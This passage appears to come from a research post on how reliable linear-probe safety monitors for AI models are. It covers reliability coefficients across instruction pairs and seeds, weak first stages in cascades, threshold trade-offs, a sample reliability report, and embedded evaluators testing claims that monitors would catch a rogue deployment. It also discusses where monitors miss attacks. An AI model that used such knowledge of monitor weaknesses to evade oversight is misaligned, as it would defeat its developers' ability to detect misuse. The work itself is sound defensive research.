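The illustrative monitor shows that the required values of Φ are achievable. If each probe has its own instruction pair and seed, the best estimates of the variance components give a Φ of 0.75 with three probes, which is enough for escalation, and 0.92 with twelve, which is enough for blocking. However, the component for instruction pairs could be as large as 0.35, rather than the estimated 0.10. In that case, with the other components at their estimates, escalation would require five probes and blocking eighteen.

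| Design | Φ | Φ if the pair component is 0.35 | Allowed use, on Φ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.50 | 0.40 | Logging |
| One pair, ten seeds | 0.61 | 0.47 | Logging |
| Five pairs, two seeds | 0.84 | 0.77 | Escalation |
| Eighteen probes, each with its own pair and seed | 0.95 | 0.92 | Blocking |

Even eighteen linear probes add negligible computation. The hard part is writing eighteen equivalent instruction pairs or, for a misuse monitor, collecting eighteen separate training datasets. If this is impossible, as it may be for rare dangers, the monitor should send its alarms to a second check instead of blocking anyone by itself.

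### Whether a cascade can tolerate a weak first stage

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage of a cascade only escalates traffic to the next stage, so it can flag much more than a monitor that refuses requests. A weaker classifier that takes less compute can then be good enough, and on this view requiring a reliable probe in a cascade wastes effort.

The argument holds for false alarms. Suppose a second check clears 99% of the false alarms in the earlier example and confirms 95% of the harmful cases. About 100 of the 9,999 false alarms and 86 of the 90 harmful cases would remain, raising the share of correct alarms from 0.9% to 46%. This is why the proposal allows a false-positive rate as high as 5% at the escalation stage and doesn't require flags on harmless conversations to repeat there.

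But a cascade can't catch attacks that its first stage misses. In the example, it detects 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, of harmful conversations. If a retrained first-stage probe caught only 70%, the cascade would catch at most 70%.

A developer can compensate for a noisy probe by lowering its threshold, but this escalates more harmless traffic. In an illustrative case, a single probe has a Φ of 0.50 and a threshold that escalates 5% of harmless traffic. About 16% of equally good probes would miss a harmful conversation one standard deviation above that threshold. Reducing this to 5% requires a threshold that escalates 11.7% of harmless traffic, which more than doubles the work of the second check. Averaging three probes achieves the same reduction while still escalating only 5% of harmless traffic, with almost no extra computation.

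In both published cascades, the probe also affects the final decision. Anthropic's system gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier's 0.45, so 55% of any random error in the probe's score carries into the final score. Google DeepMind's cascade uses the language model only when the probe's score is in a middle range, and the probe alone decides cases with higher or lower scores. A probe used this way blocks some prompts by itself, so for those prompts it should meet the requirements for blocking.

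### What a report should contain

Gao's contract covers the target, the alarm unit, the timing and the baseline for comparison. A reliability report should add the evidence required for each grade above. This invented example describes the design with five pairs and two seeds.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Sends conversations to a second model; blocks nothing |
| Facets varied | Ten instruction pairs crossed with five seeds |
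| Facets fixed | Training facts, layer, checkpoint, input wording |
| Test material | 200 harmless conversations sampled from traffic |
| Φ | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.85, allowing for uncertainty about pairs only) |
| Standard error | 0.31, in units of the score before the sigmoid |
| Harmless flags that repeat | 55% |
| Harmful flags that repeat | 94% |
| Detection | 90% of 200 labelled cases (85% to 93%) |
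| Certified false-positive rate | 5% of conversations, at 95% confidence, from 1,000 conversations |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 10,000, so about 0.2% of alarms are correct |
| Last retest | Date, checkpoint, and error rates at the old and new thresholds |

The list of fixed facets is as important as the coefficient, because a Φ of 0.84 across instruction pairs and seeds is no evidence that the monitor will stay reliable after a model update. The developer should also publish the variance components so that others can calculate Φ for a different design.

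Some of this information would help attackers, particularly a breakdown of which attacks the monitor misses, but outside evaluators could check those results in private. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test its claims about the monitors on its internal agents. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue deployment and are trustworthy. An evaluator with that access could also retrain the monitor with a new seed and dataset and count how many of last month's alarms the retrained version also raises.
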